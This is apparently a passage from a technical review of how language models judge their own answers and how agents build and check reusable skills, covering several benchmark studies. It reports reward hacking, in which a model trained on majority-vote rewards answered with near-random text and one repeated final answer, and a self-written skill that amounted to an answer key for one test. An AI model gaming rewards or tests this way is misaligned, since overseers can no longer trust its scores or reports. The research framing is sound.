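The two results are compatible because the answers came from different sources. In *The Future of Facts*, the experimenters supplied each score, which was correct half the time. Song and colleagues had each model judge only answers it had produced, and a model that misremembers a score may find its own version convincing. If GPT 5.4 could spot its own wrong scores as well as it spotted altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. *The Future of Facts* did not test this, and the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions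 give reason to doubt it.

After training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and new answers as true. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held a given chart position a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. An agent that relies on a model's memory to check its notes could therefore approve instructions for an outdated version of a program.

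### How often a model picks its right answers

A model can gain from filtering and still discard many of its right answers. Jain measured this shortfall in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, using 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash each produced eight answers to every problem and then used their own judgement to choose one. GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight on 54.7% of problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%, a shortfall of 12.8 percentage points.

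Jain also reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If that improvement is measured from the accuracy of a single answer, GPT-5.4-mini was right about 35% of the time on a single try, and its judgement added about 7 points. So its generation-verification gap was positive, even though it missed nearly two thirds of the available gain.

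Jain then tested other models as verifiers. A stronger model from another family picked right answers 3.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, and a weaker one picked them 2.3 points less often. These differences amount to three and two of the 86 problems, respectively, and could easily be due to chance. Choosing the most common of the eight answers did not help either, because the answers to these problems varied too much.

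The shortfall of 11 problems is more substantial, but any imperfect judge will have some shortfall, since a model cannot pick a right answer it has not produced. Jain also found that the better problem-solver of the two models had the larger shortfall, and concludes that the shortfall grows with ability and limits how far a single model can improve itself. Results from two models on one kind of question are weak evidence for that conclusion.

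### Whether the gap grows or shrinks with ability

Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 37 models and nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the generation-verification gap for a judge that answers yes or no. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing by judging their own answers, while older models gained a little. Models gained most when the judge came from a different model family.

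One reason is that models tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Training the Qwen models to reason also made them more likely to accept their own errors, although it made them better at judging answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model has already removed the errors it can detect by the time it finishes, so a second check finds few more. The counts of "let me check" are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

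These studies appear to disagree about ability, but they measured several different things.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gain from filtering, as a share of the room for improvement, in base models | Rises with pretraining compute |
| Song and colleagues | Gain from filtering in percentage points, in base models | No clear trend |
| Lu and colleagues | Gain from filtering in percentage points, mainly in models with further training | Close to zero for the strongest reasoning models |
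| Jain | Selection shortfall in two recent models | Larger for the better problem-solver |
| *The Future of Facts* | Accuracy at judging facts compared with recalling them | Opens early in training and closes as the model learns the fact |

Jain's result and a growing gap can both be true of the same models. Suppose an older model is right 30% of the time on a single try, has a right answer in 50% of its batches, and picks a right answer from 40% of them. Its gap and its shortfall are both 10 points. A newer model scores 40%, 75% and 55%, so its gap is 15 points and its shortfall is 20. The newer model improves more on its first answer, but it also more often fails to pick a right answer when the batch contains one.

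The difference between Song and colleagues' results and Lu and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile by arithmetic, but it may reflect differences in how their models were trained. Song and colleagues also ran tests in which one model judged another. A better judge widened the gap, and a better problem-solver narrowed it because its errors were harder to detect. When a model judges itself, both abilities change at once, so the gap can widen or narrow. Probably no general rule links ability to the size of the gap, and a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

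### Training on majority votes

Errors in judgement do more harm when a model learns from them. Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models became more accurate on a single try, but large batches of their answers became less likely to contain a right one. This loss of variety did not occur when the answers were filtered using correct labels, but it did when a larger model judged a smaller one, because the larger model accepted some wrong answers and the smaller one converged on them.

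Majority voting is a popular substitute for a judge. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as right. This often works in mathematics because correct solutions arrive at the same number, while wrong ones tend to give different numbers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes an experiment that used the vote as a reward to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without access to the correct answers. The model produced 32 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that matched the most common one.

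At first this worked well. The model's accuracy on problems from other competitions roughly doubled. With two of the three training sets, its best results matched those of a model trained on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on correct answers.

Then its accuracy collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment, because the model had started to answer every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This strategy maximizes a reward for agreement, since 32 identical answers always match the majority.

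Three remedies helped:

- Stopping early avoided the collapse, but it needed a small set of problems with known answers (1% of the training set was enough) to show when accuracy had peaked.
- Taking the votes once from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and brought the model close to the results of training with correct answers. The share of votes for the most common answer was good enough to identify the easy problems, so this remedy needed no labels.

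The collapse seems to occur across training set-ups. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested majority-vote training under many settings and found the same rise and fall in accuracy in all of them. Early on, training on the votes matched or beat training on correct labels on three benchmarks. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

Voting is also hard to apply to skills. Two correct scripts rarely have the same text, so an agent would have to compare their results. It could write ten versions of the scan script, run them on the same file and keep one that gives the most common mass. This would catch a mistake in a single version. But if all ten versions assume that the mesh is closed, they could give the same wrong mass for a part with a hole.

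### Building better judges

Some model judges may do well even though models have a poor record of judging themselves. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that combines the verdicts of 33 models, none of them especially reliable. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver chose one of those answers. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

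| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten leading verifiers | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Weaver reduced the selection shortfall to 4.2 points, compared with 19.7 points for majority voting. Having the model verify its own answers worked no better than taking its first answer.

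Weaver's advantage comes from giving more weight to the better verifiers, which it has to identify without knowing the right answers. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, how often they agree depends only on how accurate each one is and what share of the answers are right. Weaver can therefore estimate each verifier's accuracy from the agreement rates of many pairs. It also discards the worst verifiers and uses a small labelled sample, typically 5 to 10 questions, to estimate the share of answers that are right.

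The assumption that verifiers make independent mistakes is only roughly true. Adding more verifiers helped less and less, because they tended to be wrong about the same hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a set of very difficult problems where few of the sampled answers were right. Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computing, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the verifiers' combined verdict. It kept about 98% of the accuracy.

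Even a perfect selector can only choose from the answers it has, but a verifier's comments can sometimes help a model write a better one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) tested a method that uses the evidence from checking to write new candidates and then chooses again. The method beat plain selection in 9 of 16 comparisons, tied in 4 and lost in 3. On programming problems where all five original answers were wrong, it produced a correct answer 15% of the time with a Gemma model and 3% of the time with a Qwen model. Some of these successes might have come just from trying again, but they show that a model can sometimes solve a problem even when its first answers are all wrong.

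The strongest evidence for trained judges comes from written mathematical proofs. A proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare, and a proof checker can't check it until somebody translates it into formal code. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs written by a model, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to list each proof's flaws and predict its score.

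This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right low score but invent the flaw. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real and made the verifier's reward depend on those judgments. The second model's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When asked to assess its own proofs, the model tended to call them correct even if the verifier easily found errors in them. The researchers then changed the reward so that about a quarter of it depended on how accurately the model assessed its own proof. The model now received a higher reward for admitting a real error than for claiming the proof was correct.

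As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any flaws it reported. If no examination found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human scorers entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

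The finished model wrote and judged its own proofs. On the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times before revising any. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results do not depend on the model's own judgment of its proofs. On problems it failed to solve, the model could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

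Written proofs had no easy and reliable check, and training produced a usable one. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that agents can extend their own capabilities only where answers are easy to check. However, the training started from expert scores and people designed each stage, which is different from an agent writing its own verifier for a new task. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a proof valid. In a field where experts often disagree, the initial scores would be noisier, and a verifier trained on them would probably be less reliable.

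## Experiments that remove the check from skill-building agents

A model that misjudges its own exam answers might still build good skills, because an agent can run what it writes and see what happens. To measure how much checking contributes, researchers use an ablation, which compares the same agent's scores with and without its check. Ablations work best when the two versions differ in only one way, which is hard to arrange because a check usually serves two purposes.

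The check can filter which skills the agent keeps, and it can give feedback on what to fix. Suppose the machine shop weighs a part and finds that the scan script's answer is wrong. That verdict is enough to discard the script. If the agent also learns that the answer was 30% too low and that this part's mesh has a hole, it can repair the script. Removing the whole check takes away both filtering and feedback, so a lower score does not show which one the agent needed.

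### Early tool-makers and Voyager

LATM ("large language models as tool makers") is a 2023 system in which a model writes a Python function for a type of problem and stores it for later questions. Li lists its admission check as a unit test, a short program that runs the code on a case with a known result. This test mainly filtered tools, whereas CREATOR, also from 2023, used error messages as feedback. Its model wrote a general tool, called it with the details of the problem, and used the error message to repair the tool if it crashed.

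People chose the problems for both systems. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe in *VOYAGER*, chooses its own. It repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. It bases the choice on the agent's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures.
2. The agent retrieves the five most relevant skills from its library, and GPT-4 writes a program that can call them.
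3. The program runs in the game, which returns error messages and notices such as "I cannot make an iron chestplate because I need: 7 more iron ingots".
4. Another instance of GPT-4 reads the task and the state of the game and decides whether the program succeeded. If it failed, this judge suggests what to do.
5. The agent stores a successful program under a description of what it does. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program. If the fourth version also fails, the agent moves on to another task.

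Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents. Removing the judge, called self-verification, reduced the number of items by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback.

The 73% drop combines several effects. Without the judge, the agent lost its filter, the judge's suggestions and its signal to stop, so it wrote four programs for every task, even if the first one worked. If each program used one of the 160 rounds, the agent had time for only 40 tasks. Some of the drop may therefore reflect wasted rounds rather than bad skills.

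The term "self-verification" is also misleading, because Voyager's judge could read the true state of the game and did not have to rely on GPT-4's opinion of its own code. For a task such as mining three logs, it only had to count the logs in the inventory. This is close to an execution check with a model reading the result. Li lists Voyager's check as a unit test, but the agent had no prewritten test for each task. The judge still sometimes failed to recognise that an agent carrying spider string had killed a spider. Its instructions also counted any eating task as successful if the hunger bar was full, which would be wrong if the bar had been full beforehand.

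Some tasks left no such evidence. The version of GPT-4 in use could not process images, so it could not judge whether a house looked right. For building tasks, people judged the results instead and told the agent what to correct.

A judge alone was not enough to make an agent successful. The researchers gave the same self-verification module to Reflexion, an agent that reflects on its failures, and it collected only five items in each of three trials. AutoGPT, which had no such module, collected between 11 and 25. Voyager also needed a good choice of tasks, and it collected 93% fewer items when the researchers had tasks chosen at random.

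### Testing skills for the web

Websites seldom record success as clearly as Minecraft's inventory does. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent explored a website and practised tasks that it proposed for itself. A model judged each attempt's success from screenshots, the agent's actions and the results of its code. The agent turned successful attempts into Python functions, then ran and debugged them. If a function needed inputs, such as the colour of a pill, a model made up test values.

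This testing gave the agent useful feedback. For example, a function for identifying pills failed because its instruction to click "Search" matched several buttons. The agent repaired the function by specifying the button more precisely.

SkillWeaver's functions raised an agent's success rate by 31.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, and by 39.8% on a set of live websites. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 28% would count as 40%. Both gains compare an agent that has the functions with one that does not, so they don't measure how much of the benefit came from checking the functions.

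In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the filter. Their method, ASI (agent skill induction), starts with a task attempt that a model judge has rated successful. The agent turns parts of its recorded actions into functions, such as one that searches a shop for a product. It then rewrites the record to call these functions and tries the task again.

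Before the new attempt, ASI deletes any ordinary actions that follow the last function call. Otherwise, if the original record ended with the agent sending the right answer to the user, the agent could repeat that step and succeed even if the new functions did nothing. Now it has to finish the task using what the functions found. ASI stores the functions the agent called only if the judge approves the new attempt and every call changed the web page.

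Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks without skills and 40.4% with ASI. A similar method called AWM, which stores written instructions without testing them, reached 36.3%. ASI was also more selective. New programs passed its test on 15.6% of turns, while AWM added skills on 31.4%.

To find out why ASI did better, the researchers gave the agent tested functions that it could read but not call. This version scored 4.2 percentage points higher than one with untested written instructions, and the researchers attributed the gain to testing. But the skills had also changed from loose text to code, which may have made them clearer. A comparison with an agent given untested functions would better isolate the effect of testing. Letting the agent call the tested functions added another 3.7 points, so part of ASI's total advantage did not come from filtering.

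ASI's test also requires the agent to redo part of its work. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a later comparison of skill-learning methods, removed the test from ASI because its own rules did not allow agents to repeat a task. Even an automatic check can be impractical if each use requires another run on a live website.

### A verdict without an explanation

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that feedback matters. The paper tests its method on 85 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with automatic tests. One model session writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task. A separate session, the surrogate verifier, receives the task, its input files and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. The verifier writes its own tests and, when the output fails one, explains the likely cause and suggests a repair.

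Once the output passes the verifier's tests, the system runs the skill afresh and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent learns only whether the skill passed them all. If the skill failed any, the verifier writes harder tests and the process continues. The system can use the hidden tests at most five times.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the surrogate verifier. The agent could still revise its skill up to five times and learned whether each version passed the hidden tests, but it received no explanation of failures.

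| Version, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full CoEvoSkills | 71.1% |
| No surrogate verifier, but a hidden pass/fail signal | 41.1% |
| Background documents only, with no skill-building | 42.4% |
| No skills or background documents | 30.6% |

The drop from 71.1% to 41.1% is about 26 tasks. The researchers ran each ablation only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. What they removed was informative feedback, not all checking. With only a pass/fail signal, building skills worked no better than reading the background documents and attempting the task directly. (The difference between those two versions is about one task.)

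The system developed each skill on the same task it used for scoring, so the final scores are not held-out results. It could also keep the version that did best on the hidden tests. But the ablated agent had the same advantage, so this does not explain the 30-point drop. The full system averaged 4.1 rounds of checking per task, which is not unusually many given that the ablated agent could make five revisions. However, the full system did spend extra computation on writing tests and diagnosing failures.

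These results seem to conflict with the GPT-4 puzzle experiments, where repeating the question until a program accepted an answer gave most of the benefit. A likely explanation is that repeated guessing works when the model has a reasonable chance of finding a right answer. A skill for a difficult professional task can fail because the agent makes the same mistake every time, such as choosing a poor algorithm. After five failures in a row, the agent still would not know which part to change.

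One task shows how the two checks worked together. The agent had to calculate, to five decimal places, how long a planet takes to orbit its star, using measurements of the star's brightness. Its second script passed all 15 of the surrogate's tests but failed the hidden tests. The surrogate allowed an error of 1%, which was far too large. After another failure, the agent replaced its search algorithm with a more accurate one.

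The surrogate then rejected the agent's better answer of 3.24156 days because it had estimated the period as 3.24158. The agent eventually passed all the tests, but the surrogate's feedback alone would not have been enough. The hidden pass/fail signal exposed the surrogate's earlier false acceptance and prompted it to write new tests. None of the reported ablations removes that signal while keeping the surrogate, so the experiment does not show how well the feedback would work on a task with no trusted test.

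### Checking skills again after storing them

A skill can pass its first test and fail later, either because conditions change or because the test covered too little. Some systems therefore keep checking skills after storing them. *SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) required a model to request each skill by name before reading its full instructions, so that the system could record which skills the model used and whether the task succeeded.

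SkillForge gives each skill an underperformance score:

score = (1 − p) × (1 − 0.5^(n/h)).

Here p is a running estimate of the success rate when the model uses the skill, n is the number of uses, and h sets how quickly evidence accumulates. If h is 10, a skill with a 40% success rate scores 0.30 after 10 uses and 0.45 after 20. When a skill's score is high, another model reviews examples of its use and either keeps or rewrites the skill.

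In this design, checking mostly provides feedback. New skills enter the library after a search for duplicates but without a test run, and the review can revise a skill but not remove it. The score can also underrate a good skill that the model uses mainly on hard tasks, because the skill will have a low success rate even if those tasks would go worse without it.

Yang and colleagues tested SkillForge on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps.

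| Version, using a model with 4 billion parameters | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SkillForge | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| No tracking of each skill's success | 83.6% | 36.3% |
| No model review | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| No skill library | 79.3% | 34.5% |

SkillForge's skill library added 8.6 points on ALFWorld and 10.1 on AppWorld. Removing either form of checking cut those gains by half to four-fifths. However, SkillForge also trains the model's weights as the library changes, so a poor skill can affect both what the model learns and the advice it receives.

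To separate these effects, the researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter model's skills to a larger model without training it further. The larger model succeeded on 26.4% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 27.9% with the initial library and 32.9% with the library from late in training. The improved library therefore helped by itself, although it contained new skills as well as revised ones.

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering more directly. Each skill has a rubric that states when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. For example, a rubric might require the agent to open a cupboard before taking something out. After each task, the system compares the rubric's result with the simulator's. The rubric may be too lenient if a failed attempt satisfies it, or too strict if a successful attempt does not.

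A model uses these disagreements to propose revisions, and a filter called the evidence gate decides whether to accept them. The gate applies the old and new rubrics to records of earlier attempts, so the agent doesn't have to repeat any tasks. Compared with the old rubric, the new one must not disagree with the real outcomes more often, reject a larger share of successful attempts, or have lower average accuracy across successes and failures. The gate tests how well the rubric predicts success, but not whether the skill's revised advice helps the agent.

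| Version of Skill-V | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Full system | 95.3% |
| Revises skills without the evidence gate | 75.0% |
| Never changes the initial library | 73.4% |
| Adds skills but never revises them | 68.8% |
| Adds skills and revises only after failures | 67.2% |

Without the gate, the model still received the disagreements and proposed revisions, so the 20-point drop is evidence that filtering helps. The system accepted 46 revisions without the gate, nine of which made a rubric worse on at least one measure. It accepted ten with the gate, none of which made a rubric worse on any measure. The version that only added skills did worse than the one that never changed its library, which suggests that unchecked additions do not reliably help.

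These differences probably overstate what filtering would do for an agent with fixed weights, because Skill-V also trains its model. Ma and colleagues took the fully trained model and changed only its library. It succeeded 78.6% of the time with no skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one, so it scored 6.3 points higher with the final library than with the initial one. The model that trained with the initial library throughout reached only 73.4%, about 22 points below the full system. Most of that gap therefore seems to come from differences in training, which could include chance.

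Skill-V also checks whether a stored skill suits the task at hand. When the agent chose skills only by how closely their descriptions matched the task, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. Adding a check of each skill's stated conditions raised this to 89.1%, and a model judge that screened out unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3%. The judge confidently rejected 29.6% of the skills it examined during training. An agent that checks skills only before storing them would miss some of these mismatches.

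### Benchmark scores in place of proof

Some agents change their own code as well as their skills. Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. It tries a change and measures the result on programming tasks with automatic tests, whereas the Gödel machine required a proof that the change would be an improvement.

The system begins with a coding agent built around a language model with fixed weights. It selects an agent from an archive, and that agent reads records of failed tasks and edits its own code to make a new version. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if the new version can still edit code. The system is more likely to select agents with higher scores, but it keeps weaker ones because they may contain a change that proves useful later.

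The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempts. So an agent can improve substantially without proving that its changes help, at least in a field that already has tests.

Benchmark scores do little to keep agents out of this system's archive, since a low-scoring agent can still join. The scores mainly guide which agents to build on, while records of failed tasks provide feedback. The researchers tested the system without the archive or without the ability to improve the agent that makes the changes, and it did worse in both cases. These ablations kept the benchmark scores, so they do not show how far the system would have improved without a check.

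### Libraries that agents hardly use

A higher score does not prove that an agent benefits from its stored skills. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two mathematical systems whose developers had reported gains from building libraries. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proven results that could help with later proofs, and TroVE stores Python functions for solving word problems.

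LEGO-Prover has an excellent filter, because the proof checker Isabelle verifies its lemmas. LEGO-Prover produced more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. Just one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more than two. A search for the lemmas' names, which would also catch slightly edited copies, found only a few more cases of reuse.

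The researchers then stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The researchers suggest that the system's gains came mainly from self-correction, since it could break a proof into smaller steps and retry those that Isabelle rejected. Unlike the self-correction in the exam experiments, this process relied on an outside check.

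TroVE made even less use of its library. It stored 15 functions while working through 3,201 questions, and only two of them contributed to later correct solutions, of which there were three. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the number of attempts the same, its accuracy rose in three of the four areas of mathematics they tested. TroVE writes 15 solutions to each question and takes a majority vote (self-consistency). The researchers credit its gains to this vote and to the variety of ways it produces solutions.

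A follow-up study suggests that extra computation also contributed to LEGO-Prover's results. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that turns an ordinary proof directly into formal code. On a fifth of the test problems, with GPT-4o and equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computing budgets, it solved 23.8%, so its advantage almost disappeared. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the full test set, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%, against 35.9% for the simpler method.

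The follow-up found that LEGO-Prover could copy or adapt a stored lemma in a proof, but the lemmas were usually so specific that they helped with only one problem. Isabelle could confirm that a lemma was true but not that it would be useful again, so a library can pass a nearly perfect correctness check and still add nothing.

Mathematics competitions may offer few chances to reuse functions. The researchers suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common. An agent that searches the same website every day has more reason to reuse a function, and Voyager shows that such reuse is possible. In a new Minecraft world, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in an average of 19 rounds with its old library and 36 without it. It succeeded in all three attempts with the library and in two of three without it.

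## Comparisons of self-written skills with human-written ones

An agent that gets no benefit from its own skills may be bad at writing them, or it may be unable to use any skill well. Testing the agent with human-written skills helps distinguish these explanations. If it does better with those than with its own on the same tasks, it can evidently use a good skill, and the problem is how it writes or stores its own.

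### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to make this comparison. Its 87 tasks span eight fields and include finding flood-prone stations from river measurements and scheduling work in a factory. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. A program tests each result, so no person or model has to judge it. Contributors took the human-written skills from public collections or their own experience, and the organisers rejected any that contained file names or answers from the tasks.

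These curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. The researchers also tested self-written skills on three of the combinations. One session of the agent received the task, its files and a guide to writing skills, and was told to write skills for this type of task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

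| Setup | No skills | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2 points) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. A few trials with self-written skills are missing, but counting them all as successes would add at most about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues cite a much smaller loss of 1.3 points from an earlier version of the benchmark, along with a gain of 16.2 points from curated skills. The loss from self-written skills has therefore changed across versions, while the benefit of curated skills has been stable.

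The agents wrote these skills before anyone had attempted the task, and nothing tested them before use. The results therefore support the weaker version of the claim, that unchecked additions do not reliably help, but they don't show that the lack of checking caused the loss.

### Why the self-written skills did badly

To find the cause, Li and colleagues read the records of a few runs, chosen mostly because the three conditions gave very different results. They found several unrelated problems.

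In 10 of the 12 runs examined in the Codex and Gemini CLI setups, the agents never listed, read or mentioned their skills, so the skills had no influence on whether those runs succeeded. (The Gemini records omit tool outputs, so for Gemini the researchers inferred this from the agent's behaviour.) This makes the losses in the table harder to explain, because an agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent without any. Either the agents opened their skills more often in the hundreds of unexamined runs, or those runs differed from the baseline in some other way.

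In the Claude Code setup, writing skills could interfere with the task, because both sessions ran inside the same trial. One task was to export a 3D scene to another file format. In the writing session, the agent produced a correct export and verified it, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it was told not to solve the task. The record ends before the agent finished writing the skill. Agents with no skills and agents with curated skills passed this task.

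Some self-written skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the human-written skill used several checks, including a cross-check on the signal's repeating pattern. The self-written skill left out the cross-check and accepted such a wide range of values that its own implausible result passed.

The best result for self-written skills was misleading. On a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The self-written skill named that page's faulty components and listed every element the test would inspect, so it would be little help with another page.

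Only the confident mistakes are clearly failures of checking. An agent that can't find a skill needs a better description or index, and the lost 3D export was a flaw in the experiment's design. The answer-key skill would have passed any check based on the same page, and only a test on a page its writer had not seen could show that it was not reusable.

### The scan with no units

Another confident mistake involved a script much like the one in the machine-shop example. The agent has to calculate a mass from a 3D scan in STL format, which does not record the unit of length.

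In the writing session, the agent assumed that the coordinates were in millimetres. It recorded this in the skill as a "critical gotcha" and bundled a script that always applied a conversion factor of 1,000. In both trials, the agent in the solving session ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Every other step was correct. The human-written skill for the same task included a warning not to assume millimetres and a note that no conversion was needed.

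Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the task's test to also accept answers based on millimetres. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the failures on this task partly to the test. The agent's assumption was reasonable, but the original test was too narrow to allow for it.

The skill was still flawed because it stored a guess about the unit as fact. If the next customer's scanner worked in centimetres, the script would return a wrong mass with no warning. Testing the script on a 2 cm cube would not expose this, because whoever made the test file would also have to choose a unit, and the same agent would probably choose millimetres again. Weighing one real part would show which unit was right. Without a scale, the safest skill would ask for the unit or report the mass calculated with each unit.

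### Skills revised against scored trials

Agents do much better when they can try a skill, see its score and revise it. CoEvoSkills showed this on the same tasks it used for final scores. Later systems use at least partly separate tasks for practice and testing.

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a practice version of each SkillsBench task. Four agents attempt it, each with a different plan, and the task's tests score them. Another agent compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill. A separate session then audits the skill for details that would not carry over, such as file names copied from the practice data. In the second round, new agents use the skill on the practice task, and the agent that wrote it fixes whatever misled them. The final score comes from the original task.

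With Claude Opus 4.6, agents passed 29.9% of trials without skills, 32.0% with skills written in a single pass and 43.6% with human-curated skills. SkillEvolver reached 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two. Watching agents use the skill also exposed problems unrelated to its content. One skill for planning household tasks was correct, but agents failed every trial because its description didn't seem to fit and they didn't open it. After the writer changed only the description, they opened it and passed every trial.

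The same paper tested SkillCreator, which had the same practice tasks, including their tests and solutions, but used models to grade the attempts. It reached only 33.9%, 23 points below SkillEvolver. Around 10 of those points come from the 20 tasks that the agent could already do without skills. SkillEvolver wrote no skills for these tasks and kept the agent's original score, while SkillCreator wrote skills that cut the agent's success on them by about half. The remaining difference between SkillEvolver's execution check and SkillCreator's model judge fits the idea that better checks permit larger gains, although SkillEvolver also benefited from trying four distinct plans.

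Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, went a step further. Their agent follows written instructions for improving skills, and those instructions are themselves a skill that the agent can revise. It first improves the instructions on a few practice problems and then uses them to produce a skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. With GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness, the pass rates were:

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Self-written, not revised | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
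|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 41.4% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 45.7% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 42.9% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 17.8% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 67.1% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 51.1% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
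| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| **All (83)** | **45.5%** | **42.9%** | **56.4%** | **60.7%** |

Revision raised the self-written skills from slightly below the no-skill baseline to 15 points above it. Their lead over human-written skills is less secure, because most of it comes from the five mathematics tasks. Without those tasks, Skill∞ would score about 58.7% and the human-written skills about 57.5%. The human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

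In cybersecurity and finance, Skill∞ did no better than an agent with no skill. Every SkillsBench task has an automatic test, so having one was not enough to produce a useful skill in these two fields. For the same reason, the differences between fields can't show what would happen in a field without automatic tests.

### How close the practice was to the test

Skill∞ used the practice tasks released with SkillEvolver. These differ from the test tasks in data, file names and sometimes subject, but have the same structure, kind of output and form of test. The agent is allowed to read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. It also compares versions of a skill on a separate validation set, and the paper does not explain how that set relates to the final test tasks.

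The agent practised on a scored task closely related to the test task. The data differed, so it couldn't copy answers, but it could learn what earns a high score. The agent's 4-point lead shows that such practice can replace a good deal of human expertise. It doesn't show that an agent would write better skills than a person with the same information, because the people who wrote the curated skills worked independently of the benchmark.

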